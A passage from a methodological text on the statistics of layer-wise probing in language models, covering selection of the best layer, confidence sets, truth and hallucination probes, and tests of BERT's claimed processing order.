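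The choice of direction can depend on the dataset, just as the choice of layer does. The SD probe's honesty direction is the activations for "Yes" minus those for "No", the opposite of what one would expect. Its inventors chose this sign because it worked better in their experiments. Reversing it would change the 0.196 in the table to 0.804, but would also change the 0.956 to 0.044.

Changing the selection rule for two probes after seeing which layers it picked could have biased the comparison. The change was meant to help those probes, and they fail at both layers, so the main conclusion holds. But some details depend on the change. For example, von Klinski and colleagues report that every earlier probe except SD is below chance when false answers obey the instruction, but RepE scores 0.520 at layer 4.

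Better training data made more difference than the choice of layer. Von Klinski and colleagues took a probe trained on simple true and false statements and added examples in which an instruction demands the false answer. Both probes use layer 20, but the original scored 0.105 on the instruction test and the new one scored 1.000. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the added examples closely match what the test measures. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 on characters with a shared prompt is better evidence, because none of the training examples involve characters.

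### Separate data, nested folds or a fixed layer

Researchers commonly avoid selection optimism in three ways. Each gives a fair score for the kind of data it uses, but the scores measure different things.

| Method | Items behind the final score | What the score describes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate validation data | The test part only | The chosen layer | Less data for each step |
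| Nested cross-validation | All | The whole procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a probe | The chosen layer may differ between folds |
| Layer fixed in advance | All, with ordinary cross-validation | The fixed layer | It may not be the best layer |

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) use separate validation data to choose the layer. Each prompt assigns an action to each of eight things and asks about one of them, and a probe predicts that thing's action from the activations. They fit the probes on 200 trials, choose the layer on another 200, refit that layer's probe on all 400, and test it on the last 200.

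The choice of layer is unstable because the parts of the data used to make it are small. With 200 trials and an accuracy of one half, the standard error is 0.035. For the difference in accuracy between two layers whose results have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.022, so layers within two percentage points of each other are almost interchangeable. For 10 of the 16 models, the chosen layer changed between random seeds. Ravulapalli and colleagues say repeated selection should produce these changes. The instability doesn't invalidate the accuracy they report, but it would undermine a claim that the information is in a particular layer.

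Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. In the version that Lee and colleagues use as a check, the researcher:

1. Splits the data into five parts and sets one aside for testing.
2. Splits the other four parts into three, and uses ordinary cross-validation on them to score every layer.
3. Picks the layer with the highest score, fits its probe on all four parts and tests it on the part set aside.
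4. Repeats this until each of the five parts has been the test set, and averages the results.

For 32 layers this takes 485 fits, compared with 160 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The extra fits take little time for linear probes. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to score every layer of a model with ordinary cross-validation on 5,000 examples.

Related items, such as two windows from the same person, have to stay together here too, at both levels of the split.

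Fixing the layer in advance avoids selection. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset that Lee and colleagues tested, probes had a mean AUROC of 0.941 at the middle layer, 0.918 at the last layer and 0.952 at the best layer. The middle layer scored only 0.011 below the best, and part of that difference may arise because choosing a layer for its high score can inflate the score. For the five public EEG models, always using the output stage would have scored slightly higher on average than choosing by validation.

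The researcher has to choose the layer before seeing the scores, either by a rule, such as half the network's depth, or from an earlier study. When there are few labelled examples, a fixed layer is a good choice for building a working detector or comparing models. It can't show where a curve peaks, which requires the scores of all layers and a measure of how uncertain the peak's position is.

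## Truth and hallucination probes: how precisely a peak can be located

To show where in a network a model represents truth, a paper needs a fair score for one layer and evidence that the other layers are worse. Recent papers on truth and hallucination probes name many peaks, but in most cases the data can only narrow the peak to a region of the network, not to a single layer.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probed three language models with seven or eight billion parameters, storing each weight in four bits to fit the models on a small graphics card. The probes classified answers as correct or false on four datasets: TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong), HaluEval (questions with a background text), FEVER (claims about facts in Wikipedia) and a synthetic set of simple facts. The table gives the block,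 or layer, with the highest AUROC, first for a linear probe and then for a probe with two hidden layers.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) | Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 blocks) | Highest AUROC per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 13, 14 | 16, 16 | 19, 19 | 0.908 to 0.925 |
| HaluEval | 15, 15 | 18, 18 | 19, 25 | 0.998 |
| FEVER | 17, 17 | 14, 15 | 20, 21 | 0.927 to 0.960 |
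| Synthetic | 32, 28 | 18, 20 | 17, 18 | 0.999 to 1.000 |

The location of the peak depends on the dataset and, in seven of the 12 cases, on the type of probe. On HaluEval, the two probes for Qwen peak six blocks apart, with AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.998. Each dataset has 400 items, 80 of them for testing. The AUROC is therefore the share of about 1,600 positive-negative pairs that the probe puts in the right order, and a difference of 0.001 amounts to less than two pairs.

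On TruthfulQA, an AUROC of 0.914 from 80 items has a standard error of about 0.033. The band in Aiersilan's plots is much narrower because it reflects only the spread between three seeds, which is below 0.005 at Llama's peak. If each seed had used its own test items, the scores would probably have varied by around 0.03, so the three seeds probably shared one test set.

Aiersilan calls the peak arbitrary on the synthetic dataset, where the AUROC reaches 1.000 in several late blocks. The peak is also arbitrary on HaluEval, where Llama's curve stays near 0.998 from about block 12 to block 24. Repeated facts may also contribute to the perfect scores on the synthetic set. The set draws on only 78 facts (30 capitals, 20 chemical symbols, 20 authors and eight planets), so its 400 items must use most facts several times. Aiersilan split the items by class and does not mention keeping all items about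 the same fact on one side of the split.

The paper's practical advice to use one fixed block per model (about 15, 16 and 20) is more reliable than the peak layers it names. Aiersilan estimates that following it would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 on any dataset.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fixed one layer per model in advance, at about 44% of the depth. They measured AUROC at ten depths for three models and three concepts: whether an answer is true, whether a review is positive, and whether the model can reach a correct answer to a factual question. The fixed layer scored highest in three of the nine combinations and was 0.003 to 0.006 below the best layer in the other six. They report that the 95% intervals of the fixed and best layers overlap in every case.

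Two layers' scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so two intervals of equal width overlap until the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. A test of the difference needs a much smaller gap to reach significance, 2.77 standard errors if the two layers' errors are uncorrelated and 1.24 if their correlation is 0.8.

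The largest gap is for LLaMA-3.1-8B on the third concept. The AUROC is 0.915 at layer 14 (0.906 to 0.923) and 0.921 at layer 28 (0.913 to 0.929), so each standard error is about 0.0042. The intervals overlap by more than half their length, but the gap of 0.006 would still be significant in a paired test if the errors at the two layers had a correlation above about 0.73. That test would be too lenient because it would not correct for choosing layer 28 as the best of ten.

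Sadeghi and Becker need only the weaker claim that their layer loses little, and their data support it well. Adding 1.645 paired standard errors to the gap gives an upper bound on the loss. For LLaMA, the bound is 0.010 if the correlation is 0.8 and 0.016 if it is zero. Like the bound on the largest drop in the section on portfolio returns, this bound needs no correction for the number of layers. For the truthfulness data, it would have to be higher because the answers come in groups of about seven per question. Sadeghi and Becker point out that their intervals do not account for this grouping.

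Some plateaus are even flatter. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* reports partial correlations for the top three layers that differ by at most 0.009 in GPT-2, 0.0006 in Mistral 7B and 0.0005 in Qwen 2.5 14B. In this Qwen model, the two clusters of seeds from the first section are 0.066 apart, about 130 times that range. The order of the top three layers therefore isn't meaningful, but the paper doesn't rely on it.

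### Building a confidence set for the best layer

A confidence set for the best layer is a list of layers that contains the true best one with a stated probability, usually 95%. The researcher builds it by asking of each layer whether some other layer is clearly better:

1. For layer k, compute how far every other layer leads it on the same test items, and divide each lead by its paired standard error.
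2. Take the largest of these values.
3. Keep layer k in the set unless this value exceeds a threshold c.

If layer k is truly the best, any other layer's lead over it is due to noise, and c must be large enough that the largest such lead stays below c standard errors 95% of the time. For 32 equally noisy layers with equal correlations, c is about 2.76. This is higher than the 1.645 for a single one-sided test because layer k is compared with 31 others, but lower than the 3.6 for simultaneous limits on all 496 pairs. When the correlations are unequal, a bootstrap that resamples the same items for all layers can estimate c.

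Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, avoid the threshold by splitting the test items in half. For each layer k, they use the first half to find the rival, the other layer with the highest average score. They then use the second half to test whether the rival scores higher than k, with a one-sided paired comparison at the 5% level. Layer k stays in the set unless the test finds that the rival scores higher. If k is the best layer, no rival has a higher true score, so the test wrongly removes k at most about 5% of the time, whichever rival was chosen. This holds for any number of layers, because k is compared with only one rival.

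A variant uses the first half to choose the rival whose lead is largest relative to its noise, which helps when scores are much noisier at some layers than at others.

The method assumes that the items are independent draws from one distribution, so related items, such as seven answers to one question, have to count as one. It allows any correlation between layers and requires only slightly more than a finite variance, a condition that right-or-wrong scores always meet. The guarantee holds for large samples. The method compares averages over items, so it applies to accuracy but not directly to AUROC. Its main drawback is that it splits the items, which leaves half of them for each step, and the resulting set can change with the split.

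Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, start from intervals that contain the true scores of all candidates at once. Any conclusion that follows from these intervals is as reliable as the intervals are, even if the researcher chose the question after seeing the data. Their improvement is that a candidate hardly widens the intervals if its true score trails the best by more than twice the interval's radius. If 22 of 32 layers trail by that much, the other ten need intervals barely wider than if they had been the only candidates.

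This approach requires a bound on the size of the errors but no assumption about how they depend on each other. Zrnic and Fithian mainly use it to give an interval for the true score of the observed winner, correcting for the inflated score of a selected layer. They list identifying the true winner as one of its extensions.

Comparing layers by their separate intervals is less precise than using paired differences, because the noise that two layers share doesn't cancel. If each layer has a standard error of 0.0126 and the correlation between layers is 0.8, the standard error of a paired difference is 0.008. Simultaneous intervals for ten layers, with the simplest correction, have a half-width of 0.035, so a layer can be ruled out as the peak only if its estimate is 0.071 below the highest. With paired differences and c = 2.76, a gap of 0.022 is enough.

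### What the set promises when layers tie

On a plateau, several layers may be exactly or almost equally good, and "the set contains the best layer" can then mean different things. Kim and Ramdas distinguish three guarantees, each with a probability of at least 95%:

| Guarantee | What the set contains |
|---|---|
| Weak | At least one of the tied best layers |
| Pointwise | Any particular one of them |
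| Uniform | All of them together |

Kim and Ramdas's main method gives the pointwise guarantee, as does the procedure with c = 2.76. If ten layers tie exactly for best, each has at least a 95% chance of being in the set, but the chance that all ten are in it is only about 85% at c = 2.76. Claiming that the set contains every best layer requires the uniform guarantee, which raises c to about 3.8 for 32 layers. Kim and Ramdas modify their method to provide this guarantee. They report that an older method with the same aim, the model confidence set of Hansen and colleagues, runs slowly and tends to give very wide sets.

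The pointwise guarantee is enough for most claims about layers. A researcher who writes "the peak is at layer 20" can use the set to check whether layer 19 or 25 could be the best instead, even if the set has missed some other tied layer.

### How the set shrinks with more items

Suppose that ten of a network's 32 layers form a plateau, with true accuracies evenly spread over a range of 0.004, and that the other 22 layers are at least 0.05 lower. Suppose also that, with 1,000 test items, the paired standard error is 0.008 for every pair of layers. The set then contains every layer whose measured accuracy is within 2.76 × 0.008 = 0.022 of the highest.

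This removes the 22 lower layers but hardly touches the plateau, because 0.022 is more than five times its whole spread. The paired standard error falls with the square root of the number of items:

| Test items | Paired standard error | Gap that removes a layer | Plateau layers left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.022 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0022 | 5.1 |
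| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0007 | 2.1 |

Reducing the set to the best layer alone with 80% probability takes about 4.2 million items, because the second-best layer is only 0.00044 behind. Splitting the sample makes little difference. With 500 items in each half, the paired standard error is 0.0113, and a competing layer has to lead by 1.645 × 0.0113 = 0.019.

The same calculation gives a rough set of possible best layers for LLaMA in Sadeghi and Becker's third task. With ten layers, c is about 2.42, and at a correlation of 0.8 a layer drops out if it scores about 0.0064 or more below the top score of 0.921. Layers 14, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 28 remain, so the best layer could be anywhere from 44% to 88% of the depth. At a correlation of 0.5, layer 12 also remains.

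Layers with similar probe scores can differ in how useful they are for other purposes. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the probe's AUROC stays between 0.937 and 0.960 from layer 10 to layer 28. Sadeghi and Becker also added the difference between the average activations for true and false answers to the model's activations, choosing the strength at each layer so that it disturbed unrelated text by a small, fixed amount. The effect on the model's preference for true answers fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28, so the best layer for changing the model's answers is much easier to narrow down here than the best layer for probing truthfulness.

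### Peak regions as a share of depth

A claim about a region can hold even when no single layer can be named. Wu and Wei trained a linear probe on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labelled statements. The best layer was never the last:

| Parameters (billions) | Best layer | Share of depth | Reduction in error (1 − AUROC) from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
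| 1.5 | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

On a new test set, the best layer in any of these models could shift to a neighbouring one, but that would change the shares by only a few points. If the best layer were equally likely to be anywhere in each network, all seven would fall within a range this narrow less than once in 10,000 times. The seven models are related and were trained similarly, so this is strong evidence about Qwen2.5 but much weaker evidence about language models in general.

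The limits of 64% and 80% are the lowest and highest of seven observed values. An eighth Qwen2.5 model that behaved like the others would have about a one-in-four chance of falling outside them. The range also comes from one task. Wu and Wei put each type of fact, such as birthplaces or political parties, entirely in either the training or the test data. This makes the test stricter, but the 36,000 test items therefore cover only some of the dataset's 37 types.

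Aiersilan's results fit the range for the same model family. Both probes for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B peak at block 19 on TruthfulQA, the same layer where Wu and Wei found the peak for the base version on other statements. With 80 test items, the exact match is partly luck, but most of Aiersilan's other peaks for this model are near that layer.

The 64% to 80% range does not carry over to other model families. In Aiersilan, the peaks on the three natural-language datasets lie between 41% and 56% of depth for Llama and Mistral and between 68% and 89% for Qwen. These bands don't overlap, although Aiersilan describes the peaks as lying in a consistent band across model families. Averaged over Sadeghi and Becker's three concepts, the best measured depth is 44% for LLaMA, 50% for Gemma-3-12B and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B. Their curves are flat enough that later layers could be nearly as good,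 but they give no evidence that the range holds generally.

### The average gain and the largest gain

Wu and Wei's last column also supports the claim that, in every Qwen2.5 model, probes for this task have lower error at some earlier layer than at the last. This claim doesn't depend on identifying which layer is best. The smallest reduction in error, 0.018, is about ten standard errors even if the noise at the two layers is uncorrelated, assuming the 36,000 items are independent.

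The average reduction is 0.048 and the largest is 0.085, but the reduction for the 72-billion-parameter model is only 0.018. Reporting a reduction of "up to 0.085" would be accurate but would overstate the benefit for that model.

*Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that intermediate layers beat the last layer by "up to 16%". An "up to" figure gives the largest gain, which tends to rise with the number of tasks and models a study covers. If the true gains on 30 tasks average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points between tasks, the largest is typically about 11 points, but the expected gain on a randomly chosen task is 3. Noise raises the maximum further, and so does using the test data to choose the best layer for each task. The percentage is also ambiguous, because a rise in accuracy from 50% to 58% is a gain of 8 percentage points or a relative increase of 16%.

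To estimate the average gain fairly, a researcher can choose the intermediate layer by a fixed rule, such as half the depth, and calculate its paired difference from the last layer on every task. The researcher can then average these differences and compute an interval, treating the tasks as the sample. Sadeghi and Becker's sweep illustrates this kind of comparison, although it ends at seven-eighths of the depth. Across their nine curves, the middle layer scores 0.014 higher on average than the layer at seven-eighths. It scores higher on eight curves, by at most 0.022, and 0.003 lower on the ninth, which is for LLaMA on the third concept.

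### Two peaks and the dip between them

Some curves appear to have two peaks with a dip between them. For the dip to be real, the layer at the bottom has to be worse than some layer on each side, so the claim needs two significant differences.

One candidate is in Sadeghi and Becker's results for Gemma on the third concept, where the AUROC is 0.885 at layer 12, 0.859 at layer 15 and 0.929 at layer 18. The climb after layer 15 is far larger than the noise. Judging by the published interval for layer 21, the drop from layer 12 to layer 15 is about 2.5 standard errors if the errors at the two layers are uncorrelated and 3.5 if their correlation is 0.5. The drop is the most striking of 81 steps in nine curves, and among that many, one step of 2.5 standard errors would be unremarkable, but one of 3.5 would be hard to attribute to chance.

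The dip doesn't appear in Gemma's curves for the other two concepts, or at the same depth in the other two models. It could be specific to this concept in Gemma, or it could come from fitting the probe, such as a poor choice of regularisation at layer 15. Scores for layers 13, 14, 16 and 17 would help to distinguish these explanations, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and a real dip should usually appear in them too.

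The most direct check is to test on new items. Sadeghi and Becker used 4,000 of the 10,359 questions that met their criteria, so more than 6,000 are left. A researcher could score layers 12, 15 and 18 on those and test only the differences between layer 15 and each of the other two. Both differences have to be significant at the one-sided 5% level, without a correction for multiple testing.

Naming the layers beforehand greatly increases the power to detect a dip. Suppose a true dip is 0.02 deep on both sides and the paired standard error is 0.0083, as in the first section's example with 1,000 items. In the data where the researcher first noticed the dip, it could have appeared at any of the 32 layers, so the difference on each side has to exceed about 3.8 standard errors. A true difference of 0.02 passes that threshold only about 9% of the time. If the researcher then tests the named layers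 on 1,000 new items, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, and each side passes about 78% of the time.

A real dip should also persist with new training texts and seeds. A dip that persists may still be specific to the dataset, and one can check this with a second dataset for the same concept.

Testing a second network provides evidence about a different claim, that networks of this kind have the dip. Suppose two models of about 70 billion parameters, each with 80 layers, both show two peaks, and their deepest dips are within five layers of each other. This is weak evidence of replication, because if each dip were noise and equally likely at any layer, they would be that close about 14% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if both models came from the same pretrained network, or if they were tested on the same dataset, since a quirk in its items could produce a dip in each. The second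 model provides a much better test if the researcher uses the first to predict the depth of the dip, then checks the two differences at that depth in the second, on items that were not used for either curve.

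## BERT and the order of linguistic tasks: comparing curves by their average layer

If scores for one task rise in earlier layers than scores for another task in the same network, researchers may conclude that the network performs the first task before the second. To compare the curves, they usually reduce each one to a single number, either its peak layer or an average layer. The average uses the whole curve, but reversals in the curve can distort it badly.

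The best-known claim of this kind comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. BERT is a Google language model with 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. Older language software often worked as a pipeline of separate programs, starting with word classes and ending with meaning. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT's layers follow the same order:

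| Place in the order | Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part-of-speech tagging | Whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on |
| 2 | Parsing | What kind of phrase a group of words forms |
| 3 | Named entity recognition | Whether a name belongs to a person, a place or an organisation |
| 4 | Semantic role labelling | Who did what to whom |
| 5 | Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing |

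They also tested three other tasks: linking words to the words they depend on (dependency parsing), naming the relation between two nouns, and predicting properties of a participant, such as whether it acts on purpose (semantic proto-roles).

### Two kinds of average layer

Each probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label. The vectors are a weighted mix of several layers, and the probe learns the weights. If s_l is the weight of layer l in a probe that can use all layers, the centre of gravity is

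E_s = Σ l·s_l.

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the centre is an ordinary weighted average of the layer numbers. But equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of 12, and so does putting all the weight on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from equal. A remaining problem is that neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so shifting weight between them often doesn't change the probe's predictions much.

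The second average uses scores instead of weights. Tenney and colleagues train a series of cumulative probes, where probe l can use layers 0 to l. If S_l is its score, the gain from adding layer l is Δ_l = S_l − S_(l−1), and the expected layer is

E_Δ = Σ l·Δ_l / Σ Δ_l,

with both sums running from layer 1 to the last layer, L.

Suppose the gains at layers 1 to 4 are 6, 3, −1 and 2 points. The total is 10, and the expected layer is (6 + 6 − 3 + 8)/10 = 1.7. The layers' shares of the total gain are 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. A probability can't be negative, so 1.7 is not an expectation in the usual sense. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* calls the measure a pseudo-expectation and reports that scores can drop in the last one or two layers.

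### Which reversals matter

Adding a layer to a cumulative probe can't lower its best possible score, because the probe can give the new layer almost no weight. A measured drop must therefore come from the test items or from training, for example because the larger probe overfits, rather than from information becoming harder to read. Since the true curve is monotone, the isotonic fit is a natural way to remove the drops.

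Rearranging the formula shows which drops change the result:

E_Δ = Σ (S_L − S_l)/(S_L − S_0), summed over l = 0 to L − 1.

Each term is the share of the total gain that is still missing at layer l. The isotonic fit leaves the sum of the scores unchanged, so a reversal in the middle of the curve has no effect on E_Δ. In the example, the scores 0, 6, 9, 8 and 10 and the fitted scores 0, 6, 8.5, 8.5 and 10 both give an E_Δ of 1.7.

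A drop at the end is more serious because S_L appears in every term. If the last gain is −3 instead of 2, the expected layer becomes −0.6, which is outside the range of layers, while the isotonic fit gives 1.2.

The last score matters most when the total gain is small. Take two tasks with an expected layer of 4 in a 12-layer network, one with a total gain of 20 points and the other with a gain of 2:

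| Total gain | Last score 1 point higher | Last score 1 point lower | Standard error from test noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.14 layers |
| 2 points | 6.7 | −4.0 | 1.4 layers |

The standard errors are based on an assumed 2,000 test items, an accuracy near 90% and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of probes. The expected layer is very imprecise for a task that probes can solve almost completely from BERT's embeddings, even if every score on the curve is precise.

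Curves with very different shapes can also share one average. All of these have an expected layer of 6:

- a gain of 10 points at layer 6 and none elsewhere
- gains of 5 points at layers 1 and 11
- a gain of 12 points at layer 5, a drop of 4 at layer 6 and a gain of 2 at layer 12

Only the first curve supports the statement that the task is handled at layer 6.

### Does sentence structure explain the order?

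Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the experimental findings but disputed the interpretation. They suspected that the distance between the relevant words matters as well as the type of task. They defined an example's context length as the distance from the first to the last word that the prediction concerns. This distance is usually short for a name, but two expressions that refer to the same person can be far apart.

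They probed BERT-base on all eight tasks except part-of-speech tagging. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts. When they compared tasks within ranges of similar context length, dependency parsing had a lower expected layer than named entity recognition in every range. But if all the dependency examples have a context length of at least 9 and all the named entity examples have one of 3 to 5, dependency parsing appears to come later. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the combined data because the groups have different sizes.

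To compare two tasks fairly, Slobodkin and colleagues give both the same distribution of lengths. They take the difference between the tasks' expected layers in each length range, then average these differences, weighting each range by its share of one task's examples. For one pair of tasks, this made the difference more than 50 times larger, a change of 1.24 layers. For another pair, it removed 86% of the difference, or 0.73 layers.

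This average isn't exactly the expected layer that a dataset with those lengths would give. The expected layer is a ratio, so pooling the examples gives more weight to length ranges with larger gains. Suppose short and long examples are equally common, with gains of 2 and 18 points and expected layers of 3 and 7. The two layers average 5, but with accuracy as the score, the pooled curve has an expected layer of (2 × 3 + 18 × 7)/20 = 6.6. Reporting the expected layer separately for each length range, as Slobodkin and colleagues also do, avoids this problem.

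Choosing the lengths freely for each task can produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks. In one of them, named entity recognition comes after semantic roles, which reverses their claimed order. This count is less damaging to the claim than it sounds, because it is only about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders and includes extreme cases in which all of a task's examples have similar lengths. Some pairs of tasks kept their order whatever the lengths.

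Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, find no conclusive support for dividing BERT's layers into pipeline stages. Their probe, GridLoc, accounts for token positions as well as layers, and they examine how the results vary across random seeds and training rounds. They find stronger regularities than those between layers. They accept that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but conclude that layer depth may not be the best way to explain it.

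The original claim holds only as an average order for particular datasets, which another group reproduced. This order doesn't show that the type of task causes it, or that BERT finishes one step before starting the next. Tenney and colleagues give counterexamples. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe for names changes its label for "toronto" from a place to an organisation between layers 3 and 7. The probe for semantic roles reaches its final label by layer 2 or 3, although semantic roles come after names in the average order.

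### "Concept Depth" and the definition of difficulty

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly that language models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained a linear probe at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, on nine datasets covering facts, emotions and reasoning.

The claim that easier concepts appear in earlier layers needs a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the probes. Jin and colleagues have one: they measure how accurately another model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, answers when asked directly. But they also call a dataset easy if probes do well in early or middle layers, and complex if probes do well only in deep layers or not at all. Under that definition, easy concepts would appear earlier in any network.

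| Dataset | Accuracy when asked | Category from the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coinflip (is the coin still heads up?) | 0.508 | Complex |
| Counterfact (true and false facts) | 0.528 | Complex |
| CommonClaim (common knowledge) | 0.561 | Easy |
| Sarcasm (headlines) | 0.658 | Easy |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 0.704 | Complex |
| HateEval (hate speech) | 0.764 | Easy |
| Cities (locations of cities) | 0.769 | Easy |
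| STSA (film reviews) | 0.903 | Easy |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.937 | Easy |

The two measures agree only partly. CommonClaim is the third hardest dataset by accuracy, but its probe scores level off in early layers. If the three "complex" labels were assigned at random, they would fall on datasets at least this hard in 4 of 84 cases, or about 5%. This is weak evidence that difficulty is linked to the shape of the curves. Whether it is linked to depth is unclear, because the "complex" category includes both datasets where the score rises late and datasets where it stays low. Jin and colleagues find that accuracy tends to peak in the middle layers on both reasoning datasets, Coinflip and StrategyQA.

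They summarise each curve by two points. One is the jumping point, the first layer whose accuracy is at least 1.1 times the previous layer's. The Coinflip test set has 100 items, so an accuracy of one half has a standard error of 0.05. With a correlation of 0.8 between layers, a 40-layer model whose true accuracy is one half at every layer would show about two such jumps by chance.

The converging point is meant to show where accuracy levels off. As printed, the formula gives the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. For any curve that ends in a plateau, this is the model's final layer, so the earlier converging points in the paper must come from a different rule, plausibly the first layer from which all changes stay below 3%.

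This rule would still depend on the number of layers. If accuracy climbs evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 over the 18 layers of Gemma-2B, the steps become smaller than 3% at 78% of the depth. Over the 40 layers of LLaMA-13B, every step of the same climb is smaller than 3%, so the curve counts as converged from the start. Jin and colleagues report that larger models in a family tend to converge earlier, but larger models usually have more layers, so part of this trend could come from the measure. They mention the number of layers only to explain the irregular results on IMDb. Dividing the expected layer by the number of layers would avoid this problem.

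### Word identity and grammar in newer models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) covers 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and six languages. At each layer, one probe predicts a word's lemma, or dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*), and another predicts its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

For linear probes, accuracy on the lemma starts between 0.8 and 1.0 and declines with depth, falling from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-Large. Accuracy on inflection stays mostly between 0.9 and 1.0 across all layers. Li and Subramani interpret these results as extending the hierarchical view of BERT to newer models and other languages.

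The lemma result fits the pipeline view, but it's not surprising that the first layers identify a word, since the network has just looked up its embedding. The inflection curve is flat, so it doesn't place grammar anywhere in the order. Neither task covers sentence structure or meaning, so the experiment doesn't test most of the pipeline.

The size of the decline also depends on the type of probe. A small neural network recovers the lemma from later layers better than the linear probe does, so part of the decline reflects a change in how the models encode words rather than a loss of information.

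The expected layer would be misleading for these curves, which come from single layers and can truly fall. If a score falls steadily over 12 layers, all the gains are negative, so the signs cancel in the ratio and the result is 6.5, the same as for a steady rise. For a flat curve, the total gain is close to zero, so the result is mostly noise.

### Testing an order

Saying that one task comes before another means that its expected layer is lower, so the difference between the two expected layers needs a confidence interval. The five tasks in the claimed BERT order all use OntoNotes, a collection of texts with several kinds of annotation, so a bootstrap can resample whole documents and keep the tasks paired. The comparison should also use the same context lengths for both tasks and repeat the training with several seeds.

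Such an interval applies to one trained network. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is again a set of models. Each model contributes one difference in average layer per pair of tasks, averaged over seeds and expressed as a fraction of the model's depth.

Confirming an order of five tasks means confirming four differences, one between each pair of neighbours. If the researcher fixes the order in advance, as the classical pipeline allows, Romano and Wolf's conservative test also applies here and requires each difference to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. Suppose that each true difference is two thirds as large as its standard deviation between models. The researcher then needs about 15 models for an 80% chance of confirming a given difference, and about 25 for an 80% chance of confirming all four, if the four results are treated as independent. A researcher who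 chooses the order after seeing the data needs stricter thresholds, because there are 120 possible orders.

The claim that complex tasks need deeper layers has to be tested across tasks, so adding models doesn't strengthen it. With five tasks, the order by depth would match the order by complexity perfectly by chance 1 time in 120. If one pair of neighbours is swapped, the one-sided p-value is 5/120, or 0.042, and with two separate swaps it's 0.067. The p-value of 0.067 would be the same even if a hundred models all showed the same two swaps. Nine datasets allow more disagreement, since a rank correlation of 0.6 is enough for one-sided significance, but only if each dataset is a separate example of complexity. In Jin and colleagues' collection, two of the nine consist of film reviews and use the same question.
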